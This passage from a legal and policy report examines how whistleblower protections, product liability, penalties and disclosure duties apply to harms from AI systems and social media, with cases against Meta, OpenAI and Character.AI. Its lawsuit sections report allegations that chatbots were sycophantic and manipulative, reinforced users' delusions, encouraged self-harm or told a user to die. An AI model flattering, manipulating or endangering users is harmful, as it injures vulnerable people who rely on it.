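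SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, partly closes the gap. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which covers the leading providers. They may not punish a covered employee for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger breaks no law. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to act. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update whoever made the report every month, and inform their officers and directors every quarter.

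SB 53 is much narrower than this may suggest. It covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so contractors and most engineers are left out. A catastrophic risk means one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. A chatbot that worsens the delusions of thousands of people in separate conversations would not qualify. Neither would most of the known defects described so far. (An employee can also report a developer for violating SB 53 itself, and section 1102.5 still applies.)

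European law protects more people. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and it requires companies with 50 or more workers to have an internal reporting channel. People who report have a right to feedback, normally within three months. If they report to the authorities and nobody takes appropriate action, they may go to the press and remain protected. In an emergency, they may go to the press first. The AI Act extended this protection to reports of violations of the Act from 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. But the directive, too, covers only reports about breaches of EU law, so it protects someone who reports an AI system's behaviour only if the law regulates that behaviour. An engineer in California who works on a model used in Europe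 may also find the directive hard to invoke.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would close more of the American gap. It covers contractors and protects reports that a company has failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no threshold of 50 victims. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double back pay, and the company could not force the claim into private arbitration. The bill was still in committee at the end of 2025. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

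Even under that bill, leaking documents to a newspaper would be risky. A federal trade secrets law gives immunity to people who disclose secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't cover disclosures to journalists. Much of Haugen's influence came from her disclosures to the press, the kind American law protects least.

### Speed, completeness and cost

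| Case | Company had the information | Outsiders got it | Who paid first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla's crash snapshot | April 2019 | Late 2024 | The plaintiffs, whom Tesla later reimbursed |
| UnitedHealth's records on nH Predict | From 2019 or earlier | Due in April 2026, to the plaintiffs | The plaintiffs' lawyers |
| OpenAI's search tools (alleged) | By late 2023 | April 2026, mostly blacked out | The publishers |
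| Facebook's research on teenage girls | 2019 to 2021 | September 2021 | Haugen |
| Béjar's warning | October 2021 | November 2023 | Béjar |
| Jones's findings | December 2023 | March 2024 | Jones |

Insiders made information public faster than discovery did in these cases, mainly because they didn't have to wait for an injury, a lawsuit and a series of hearings. They also knew where to look. But they could disclose only what they had seen or could open, and readers had to trust that they had selected it fairly. Discovery tests a claim better because the company has to answer under oath and can submit its own documents in response to the damaging ones. Discovery can also obtain evidence from the people who made the decision, whom Krupski and Jones never met.

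Insiders who disclose defects often lose their careers, while the benefits go mostly to strangers. Lawyers who sue for injured people usually take a share of the winnings, so they rarely accept cases over small losses spread across many users. A state attorney general can bring such a case at public expense, but needs a reason to start. Haugen's documents gave the states a reason, but they still took five years to reach a trial.

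Protecting insiders could also change a company's decisions even if nobody reports anything. As in the earlier example of the journalist, a company that expects exposure can have good reason to withdraw a faulty system at once. Managers have reason to expect exposure when they know that any of several colleagues could safely go to the attorney general. SB 53 gives them that reason when the danger is a biological weapons risk, but seldom when it is a chatbot that flatters people in distress.

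## Liability rules and penalties that raise the cost of a known defect

How much a leaked or disclosed record costs a company depends on the legal claim it supports. American plaintiffs can choose from several claims, some of which require proof that the company knew about the flaw. For the rest, that proof is helpful but not required.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove | What proof of knowledge adds |
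| --- | --- | --- |
| Product liability for a design | The system is a product, its design was defective, and the defect caused an injury | Not required, but test records can show the risk and a safer alternative |
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care and caused an injury by breaking it | Makes the breach much easier to prove |
| Post-sale failure to warn | The seller knew or should have known of a substantial risk, and a reasonable seller would have warned users | Actual or constructive knowledge is required |
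| Punitive damages | One of the claims above, plus malice or conscious disregard of a danger | Usually decisive |
| State consumer-protection penalties | A misleading or unfair business practice, usually with no need for an injured individual | Required in some states |

### Claims for an injury

California, where families have filed many of the suits against OpenAI, doesn't follow the Restatement in requiring plaintiffs to show a reasonable alternative design. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), plaintiffs there can win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. They can also win by showing that the design caused the injury, unless the company proves that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. A provider can hardly prove that without test results, so this rule gives companies a reason to run the studies that other rules discourage.

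Negligence claims depend on what a careful company would have done, and a company isn't automatically careless because it knew about a flaw. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation and argued that OpenAI was at fault because it knew its model invented facts. The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, which had worked to reduce such errors and had warned users about them. The court reasoned that holding the company liable merely because its model can make mistakes would amount to strict liability. But Walters had an unusually weak case, because the journalist didn't believe the story and never published it. A patient who took a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice would have a much stronger one.

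The post-sale duty to warn suits hosted models in one respect, since the provider can show a notice to every user who logs in. But under the Restatement, a seller is liable for not recalling a product only if a law or regulator required the recall, or if the seller began one voluntarily and handled it carelessly. When OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August 2025, this rule would at most have required a warning. A plaintiff could answer that the provider supplies a hosted model anew in every conversation rather than selling it once, and so decides each day to supply a design it knows to be faulty.

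### Constitutional limits on punitive damages

A company that knew about a flaw has more to fear from punitive damages, but the US Supreme Court has limited them. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), it struck down a $2 million award to a man who lost $4,000 because BMW had sold him a repainted car as new. Courts now consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the compensation, and what civil penalties exist for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court added that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the compensation is already large, the limit may be an equal amount. The $200 million punitive award against Tesla over the Key Largo crash is about 4.7 times the company's $43 million share of the compensation.

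*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) bars juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit, although jurors may consider that harm when they judge how reprehensible the conduct was. This conflicts with the economic argument for punitive damages, that they make a company pay for harm to victims who never sued. In the earlier example, where one harm in ten led to payment, the company would have to pay ten times the harm, with nine parts punitive damages to one part compensation. That ratio is just within single digits, but a jury couldn't lawfully reach it by that reasoning. If only one harm in a hundred led to payment, the ratio would be 99 to 1, which would be very hard to defend even though the Court tolerates higher ratios when outrageous conduct causes only a small loss.

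### Penalties counted per violation

State attorneys general can avoid this problem because consumer-protection statutes let them seek a fine for each deceptive or unfair act without a victim having to come forward. What the company knew often matters here too. Arizona, for example, allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, meaning one where the company knew or should have known that its conduct was of the prohibited kind.

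These statutes rarely include a rule for counting violations when one statement reaches millions of people. In 2026, two New Mexico juries in separate cases against Meta counted violations very differently.

In the first case, on child safety, a lawyer defending Meta told the jury that the company had repeatedly warned that harmful content gets past its safeguards, according to Poritz (2026), in *Meta Says Child Safety Isn't Guaranteed in New Mexico AG's Trial*. "Meta disclosed this, it did not deceive anyone," he said. The state's lawyer replied that Meta knew internally that young people's safety was not its priority. The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who had used the platforms because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if informed. The jurors found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, for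 a total penalty of $375 million. For comparison, Instagram had about 195,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state in March 2024. Both figures are in New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

The second case was about privacy, hate speech and misinformation on Facebook. In September the jury found 26 statements by the company and its leaders misleading and multiplied them by their potential audience in the state, which gave nearly 43.9 million violations. That is an average audience of about 1.7 million per statement, in a state with 1.4 million active Facebook users. At $5,000 per violation, the maximum penalty was $219.5 billion. Hendricks (2026) reports in *No corporation is too powerful* that Judge Francis Mathew held that the maximum was justified but cut the total to $25 billion, or about $570 per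 violation. Mathew also found that Facebook had continued to make promises after its employees warned that it couldn't keep them.

If the second jury had counted each active user once, the maximum would have been $7 billion. Meta is expected to challenge the jury's count on appeal, Knauth and Jones (2026) report in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*. The law professor Peter Ormerod told them that the most vulnerable point was counting violations without proof that anyone saw a particular statement or relied on it. Eric Goldman, another law professor, asked, "How many times can a single person be duped by the same entity?" Meta also argues that the penalty violates its rights to due process and protection from excessive fines, and its chief legal officer said he was confident of winning. A third professor, Daryl Lim, pointed out that the penalty won't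 be overturned for its size alone, because the statute allows a penalty for each wilful violation.

While Meta appeals, the debt grows by 15% a year, or about $10.3 million a day. A company that discounts future payments at 10% a year therefore gains nothing by prolonging an appeal it loses. But the interest began only with the judgment, when some of the statements were already more than ten years old.

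Fines per violation can also bear little relation to the harm. In the earlier example, a flaw costs 12 million people $5 each, and hardly anyone sues. A penalty of $5,000 per person would come to $60 billion, a thousand times the loss. A company facing such a statute can't predict whether it will pay too little or far too much, because the amount depends largely on how a jury counts violations and how much a judge then reduces the total.

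New Mexico also asked for money to repair the harm. In August, after a second phase of the child-safety case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid held that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, the legal term for things such as pollution that injure a whole community. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, $420 million of it for treatment. He rejected a 15-year plan from the state's expert because it would have paid for harms that didn't exist yet. He also ordered changes to the platforms, including a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026).

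Including the jury's penalty, Meta owed the state $942 million in that case. This is less than six days of its 2025 profit of about $60 billion, and investors seemed unconcerned, according to the Associated Press's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

### The Meta settlement

The August settlement that ended the Oakland trial is far larger. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years. Twenty-nine states had brought the federal case, but the settlement covers 47, along with the District of Columbia and several territories. Meta did not concede the claims, and the *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) records the company's position that its actions had been reasonable and lawful at all times. The settlement needed the approval of Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who had to decide whether it was fair, reasonable and consistent with the law.

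Spread evenly over ten years, $17.1 billion is $1.71 billion a year. Meta's 2025 revenue was $201 billion, according to the Associated Press, so each payment is about 0.85% of that revenue, or just under 3% of that year's profit. At a discount rate of 10%, the ten payments are worth about $10.5 billion today. CalMatters, citing the New York Times, reported that more than $12 billion of the total is certain and that the rest is due only if other social media companies settle related claims. Meta had told the court that penalties in the case could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure legal experts called unlikely if not impossible.

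The money alone would probably not change how Meta designs its products. The required changes to those products may cost it more, because they reduce the use that brings in revenue. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists them, and the main ones for users under 18 are:

- a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
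- no notifications at night or during school hours
- no display of the number of likes
- the option of a feed that an algorithm has not personalised

Meta must also answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, accept an independent auditor and stop making misleading statements about safety features. A teenager who used to spend three hours a day on Instagram and now stops at two will see roughly a third fewer ads. The total effect is hard to estimate, because some parents will lift the limits and some teenagers will get past the age checks.

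If teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram move to TikTok, Meta loses revenue and the teenagers are no better off. To address this, the deal cuts the daily limit to one hour and extends the night block to nine hours if other platforms agree to similar terms. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said the framework's success depended on other platforms following, and called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt it (Ruwitch, 2026, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*). Wider adoption would help children and spare Meta a competitive disadvantage.

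### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI faces similar claims from families and states. Adam Raine's parents blame the design of GPT-4o for his suicide. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody stepped in. If so, the company had a record of the danger to Adam in particular as well as to users in general. His parents later alleged that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules on conversations about suicide, which would support punitive damages. In its answer, OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It blamed his death on his misuse of the product, noting that its terms barred users from bypassing its safeguards and required parental consent for anyone under 18.

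Seven more suits followed on a single day in November 2025, four over suicides and three over delusions or other psychological harm. They allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market despite internal warnings that the model was sycophantic and manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards support. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that GPT-4o had reinforced his delusions about her.

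A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, saying ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer-protection laws (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others, while appearing agreeable and compassionate. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents. OpenAI replied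 that ChatGPT has protections for children, including reminders to take breaks, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. A spokesman said the company wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

An average of 15 minutes doesn't rebut the states' main allegation, because the average can stay low even if a small group uses ChatGPT for hours a day, and the harm in the private suits mostly involves people who did. But the states will still have to identify statements or practices that misled people, which is harder than showing that the model sometimes behaves badly.

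### The defences

Software companies have long argued that they don't sell a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people sued the publisher of a mushroom guide after they relied on it and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product, though it suggested that software might be one. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court held that an algorithm New Jersey used to assess defendants awaiting trial was not a product under the state's law.

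Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, in the leading chatbot ruling, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let Garcia's product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in it. That distinction works for a missing age check but is harder to apply to sycophancy, because the design flaw consists of what the model writes. The case settled, so no appeals court reviewed the judge's approach.

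Conway also held that Character.AI owed a duty of care, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. OpenAI has a stronger argument in the Florida State case, because American law generally imposes no duty to protect people from someone else's crime unless the defendant has a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's supreme court found such a relationship between a therapist and a patient who threatened to kill a woman. To extend that duty to a chatbot provider, a court would have to decide whether the company knows about a threat, as a therapist would, when its automated system has processed it.

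Companies also deny that they caused the harm. They can point to a person's earlier illness, to other influences or to that person's decision to end their life, which courts have often treated as breaking the chain of causation. Meta made a version of this argument in New Mexico, blaming other platforms and the state's many social problems. Judge Biedscheid accepted that there were other causes but held that it was enough for Meta to be a substantial factor. He compared the state's teenagers to an unusually fragile accident victim, whose fragility doesn't excuse the person who caused the injury.

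Causation is easier to prove in a nuisance case because the state can rely on the effect on a population. In the earlier example of an update that doubled signs of psychosis or mania, a state wouldn't have to identify which seven of the 14 users the update had harmed. But individuals can still win. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent toward a young woman who said Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child, and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages.

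(California has removed one excuse. Since January 2026, a company there that developed or used an AI system can't defend itself by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously.)

Companies argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers as speech and gives users a right to receive them. Judge Conway was not prepared to hold, at an early stage of the case, that Character.AI's output was speech. The widow in the Florida State shooting suit has told the court that the amendment doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

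Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Judge Biedscheid held that it didn't protect Meta, because New Mexico was attacking the design of the platforms and not users' posts. He relied on similar rulings from other courts. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), an appeals court allowed a suit over a Snapchat filter that displayed users' speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another appeals court held that TikTok's algorithmic promotion of a deadly challenge video to a ten-year-old was the company's own expression.

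A company that claims First Amendment protection by calling its algorithm's output its own speech will find it harder to argue under Section 230 that the information came from someone else. This is a particular problem for chatbot providers, since no other user wrote the answer.

Even a company that loses on liability can use these defences to limit what a court orders. News From The States reported that Judge Biedscheid repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment as reasons he could not make Meta change its algorithm or limit infinite scroll and autoplay. Meta therefore had to pay for the effects of features that the judge felt he could not order it to change. The multistate settlement could go further on some features because Meta agreed to it.

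### The European Union's directive

The EU has settled by legislation some questions that American courts are still deciding. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. Open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

A claimant has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy. A person who became psychotic after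 using a chatbot might therefore have a claim, but someone wrongly refused a loan because of a faulty model would not. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people prove fault-based claims, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

The directive most helps claimants who can't inspect the system. Once they present enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. If the company doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective. Unlike Judge Bloom's decision on Tesla's missing crash data, the European presumption doesn't depend on the company's motive, although the company can rebut it.

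Courts must also presume a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect, they must presume that the defect caused it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. In the example with 14 cases of psychosis or mania, the presumption of causation might let all 14 people recover damages, including the seven the update didn't harm. That result is no more accurate than the one under the American rule, but the error gives the provider a reason to find out which cases the update caused.

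Companies can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, unless a member state has removed this defence. The test doesn't depend on what the particular company knew, but a company that has documented a flaw can't use this defence, because the flaw was evidently discoverable. A provider also can't avoid liability by showing that a model was safe at release if the defect came from a later update under its control or from its failure to supply a needed safety update. A sycophantic update like the one OpenAI released in April 2025 would fall under this provision if it injured someone.

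The directive provides for compensation but not punitive damages. It can make payment more likely but does not multiply the amount, so the company in the running example would still keep its system in use unless its chance of paying rose above one in three. Injuries too small to sue over will also go mostly uncompensated, unless consumer groups combine the claims in a collective action.

### Proposals in Congress

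The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would bring American law closer to the European rules. It would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers in federal court over defective designs, missing warnings and broken promises. A deployer could be liable if it substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it. Developers could not use their contracts with users to waive these rights, and states could keep stronger protections. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and the full Senate had not voted on it by the end of 2025. Like the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

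The bill would largely remove the "no product" defence. It wouldn't settle causation or the First Amendment question, so it would help plaintiffs more at the start of a case than at the end.

Other federal proposals would limit what states can do. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 that July. In December President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal state law by executive order, so the task force has to persuade judges that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or with federal law.

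In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws that impose undue burdens. The proposal would have kept general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, the kind the eight states are using against OpenAI. But the White House also recommended that states not penalise developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. Depending on the wording, such a rule could block claims like the one over the Florida State shooting without affecting the Raine case.

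### Whether product liability is worth its cost

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell doubt that product liability suits do enough good to justify their expense. They consider three benefits: safer products, prices that reflect a product's risks, and compensation for victims. For widely sold products, they argue that much of this is achieved without lawsuits, because customers avoid products with a bad reputation, regulators set safety standards, and many victims have insurance. Studies of private aircraft, cars and the whooping cough vaccine had not found that liability made them significantly safer. Polinsky and Shavell also estimate that for every dollar a victim receives, about another dollar goes to legal and administrative costs.

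John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied the same year in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They argued that a handful of studies failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there is none, that regulators miss dangers, and that many victims have no insurance or have policies that leave out much of their loss. They also objected to judging the law only by deterrence and compensation. In their view, the law gives an injured person the right to hold the wrongdoer to account, and insurance can't replace that. Polinsky and Shavell answered that those who want to keep an expensive system should have to show that its benefits exceed its costs.

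The earlier cases support both sides. An expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer discovered a change to GM's ignition switch that the company's own investigators had missed, which supports Goldberg and Zipursky. The subpostmasters' first settlement with the Post Office supports Polinsky and Shavell, since most of the £58 million went on legal costs.

The conditions behind Polinsky and Shavell's doubts about liability mostly don't hold for chatbots. They were writing about products whose risks customers can learn about and regulators police. Users may prefer a model because it is sycophantic, and no American regulator has to approve a chatbot before release. Liability can't do much to discourage use through higher prices, though, because most people use chatbots for free. Polinsky and Shavell's objection that litigation is expensive may also apply with more force to chatbots, because experts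 will have to argue in thousands of separate cases about what a chatbot did to one person's mind. A state can spread those costs over many victims by suing once for all of them, as New Mexico did. But the attorney general chooses which companies to sue and when to settle, and the victims' families can't veto those decisions.

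## Duties to disclose defects and report incidents

An attorney general can sue only over a flaw that someone has revealed, and by then it has usually hurt people. A disclosure duty can work earlier because it requires the company to report the flaw before someone else does. Existing duties differ in whom the company must tell, what triggers the duty, how fast it must act and what it risks by failing to disclose.

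| Who is told, and under which rule | Trigger | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Can apply before anyone is hurt? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investors: US securities law | A material risk | Next annual or quarterly report | Set case by case | Yes, if it threatens the company's finances |
| Regulator: US consumer products | Signs of a defect that could create a substantial hazard | 24 hours, after up to 10 working days of investigation | $17.15 million | Yes |
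| Regulator: US vehicles | The maker decides that a safety defect exists | 5 working days | About $140 million | Yes |
| Regulator: US medical devices | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause one next time | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent | Over $2 million | Yes, after a malfunction |
| Regulator: EU AI Act, most powerful models | A "serious incident" | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Rarely |
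| Regulator: California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Rarely |
| Regulator: New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Rarely |
| Deployers: EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Supplying the system | Before use | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
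| The public: SB 53 | Release of a new frontier model | At release | $1 million per violation | Yes, for catastrophic risks |

(The limits for consumer products and vehicles apply to a related series of violations, and the limit for devices to a single proceeding.)

### Investors

A company listed in the US must describe its material risks in its annual report and update them each quarter. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on how likely it is and how much it would affect the company as a whole. This test resembles Hand's formula, except that the loss is the company's own.

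In the running example, a flaw does $720 million of harm a year, and the company expects to pay $72 million of it. Accountants often treat 5% of profit as a first test of materiality, though the staff of the SEC, the securities regulator, warn against relying on it alone. For a company that earns $500 million a year, $72 million is 14% of profit and plainly worth disclosing. For Meta, which earned about $60 billion in 2025, it is about 0.1%. Even if courts awarded ten times the harm in damages, Meta's expected payment would be 1.2% of profit. The same flaw can therefore be material at a small company and immaterial at a large one, though it hurts the same number of people.

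In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested how often AI harms appear in these reports. They gathered 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026 from three public databases, which rely heavily on news coverage. They then collected 18,229 securities filings from 328 of the companies involved and extracted the passages about AI. A language model sorted the incidents and passages into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, security vulnerabilities and false information. On a sample of 100 incidents, its labels agreed closely with a human's.

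For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after. The researchers checked whether the report in force when the incident began mentioned that type of risk, and whether the company mentioned the incident in its next report or announced it separately.

| | Risk type mentioned before the incident | Not mentioned before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mentioned afterwards | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
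| Not mentioned afterwards | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Two November 2024 incidents at Alphabet, Google's parent company, show how the matching works. In the first, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. This incident counts as disclosed because Alphabet had already warned investors about harmful content from its AI. In the second, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet mentioned no risk of that type in its filings before or after the incident.

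Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, which include errors, breakdowns and attacks on the AI itself, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to independent media. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year. By chance, companies would have mentioned the risk beforehand for 29% of harms to society, but they actually did so for 1%.

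Companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%). They had warned of the risk in 58% of incidents when they provided the system to others, but in 24% when they only deployed it. Deployers are often the first to hear complaints, so investors are missing information from the companies closest to the people harmed.

The share of incidents with no disclosure before or after has fallen since ChatGPT came out, from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies don't seem to have started disclosing risks because of their own failures. Of the 972 times a company began to disclose a type of risk, only 6% came within a year of a similar incident at that company.

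Some of the improvement may be boilerplate, because a very general warning counts as disclosure. Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a warning about false answers from its Bing chatbot. When the researchers had a model check 94 of the matches, it found a description of the same kind of system or use in only 46. In 43 others the warning was general, and in 5 it didn't fit the harm at all. The finding that companies disclosed half the risks is therefore generous to them. (If any mention of any AI harm counted, 26% of the incidents would still have gone undisclosed.)

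The study's databases also miss incidents that no journalist covered, and its sample leaves out companies that had no listed shares in those years, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A missing warning doesn't prove that a company broke the law, since the risk may have been too small to matter to its investors.

The study also can't show whether a company disclosed a particular flaw its engineers had documented. If a provider knew that its model gave dangerous dosage advice in 3% of a certain kind of conversation, it could tell investors only that AI may produce inaccurate output, and Allmendinger and colleagues would count the risk as disclosed.

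A company that warns investors about something that might happen can still get into trouble if it has already happened. As Allmendinger and colleagues note, Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges that it had told investors someone might misuse its users' data when it already knew that someone had. Yahoo's successor, Altaba, paid $35 million over a data breach. Silence is safer in one respect, because since *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) shareholders can't sue over a pure omission under the main anti-fraud rule, although the SEC can still act on one.

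Research on cybersecurity supports the worry about boilerplate. Companies that warned of cyber risks used to be more likely than others to suffer a breach later, so investors could learn something from the warnings. That link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to include the warnings regardless of their exposure.

Since 2010, US law has required publicly traded mine owners to include safety violations and deaths at their mines in their financial reports. Christensen and colleagues (2017) compared these mines with others and found that injuries fell, even though most of the information was already public. An AI company could likewise publish its number of incidents or the failure rate of a named model, which would be much harder to turn into boilerplate than a paragraph on risk.

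### Makers of other products

Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act comes closest to a duty to report known defects. A manufacturer, importer or seller must notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. It must also report an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. Both duties apply even if nobody has been hurt. A company that is unsure whether it must report can take up to ten working days to investigate.

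The Commission's rules also address the problem at General Motors, where knowledge was scattered across the company. The Commission considers a company to have the information once it reaches an employee who can be expected to understand its significance, and normally allows no more than five days for the information to reach the chief executive. A report isn't an admission that the product is defective, and the Commission generally keeps it confidential at first.

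Executives can go to prison for failing to report a dangerous defect under the US Consumer Product Safety Act. In 2021 the Chinese appliance maker Gree agreed to pay $91 million because it had known for months that its dehumidifiers could catch fire and had not reported it. A jury later convicted two executives who had sold the machines in the United States, and a judge sentenced them to prison in 2025. The managers responsible for the Ford Pinto and the GM ignition switch never faced similar punishment. However, the Act covers consumer "articles", and a chatbot on its own probably isn't one.

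Carmakers must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days of deciding that a vehicle has a safety defect. Because a company could put off deciding, Congress also required early-warning reports in 2000, after tyre failures on Ford Explorers had killed people. Every quarter, larger manufacturers must submit counts of deaths, injuries, property damage claims, complaints and warranty claims, broken down by model and component.

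Early warnings help only if someone reviews them properly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) considered investigating the Chevrolet Cobalt's airbags in 2007 and again in 2010, and decided against it both times. In 2015 the transport department's inspector general found that a single employee did the first screening of consumer complaints, about 330 a day. In 2014 GM paid $35 million, the largest fine the law then allowed, for reporting the ignition-switch defect late.

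A separate 2021 order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. In October 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise, a GM subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path. It then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports. The agency fined it $1.5 million in 2024, and Cruise paid another $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false report. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the crash, which cost the company far more than the fines.

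Medical-device makers must report deaths, serious injuries, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. Including these near misses produces an enormous number of reports, so the Food and Drug Administration let some manufacturers file summaries that it kept out of its public database. In 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that the public database contained 84 reports of problems with surgical staplers for 2016, while the hidden one contained nearly 10,000 malfunction reports for that year. Surgeons choosing a stapler therefore lacked information that the agency had. The agency then ended the programme and released the old reports.

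### Incident reports on AI

The newer AI laws mostly require reports of harm that has already occurred.

The EU AI Act sets separate incident-reporting duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, and for the most powerful general-purpose models. The provider of a high-risk system must normally tell a national authority about a serious incident within 15 days, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days if the incident is widespread or disrupts critical infrastructure. But in May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone most rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later, so this duty will cover few systems before then.

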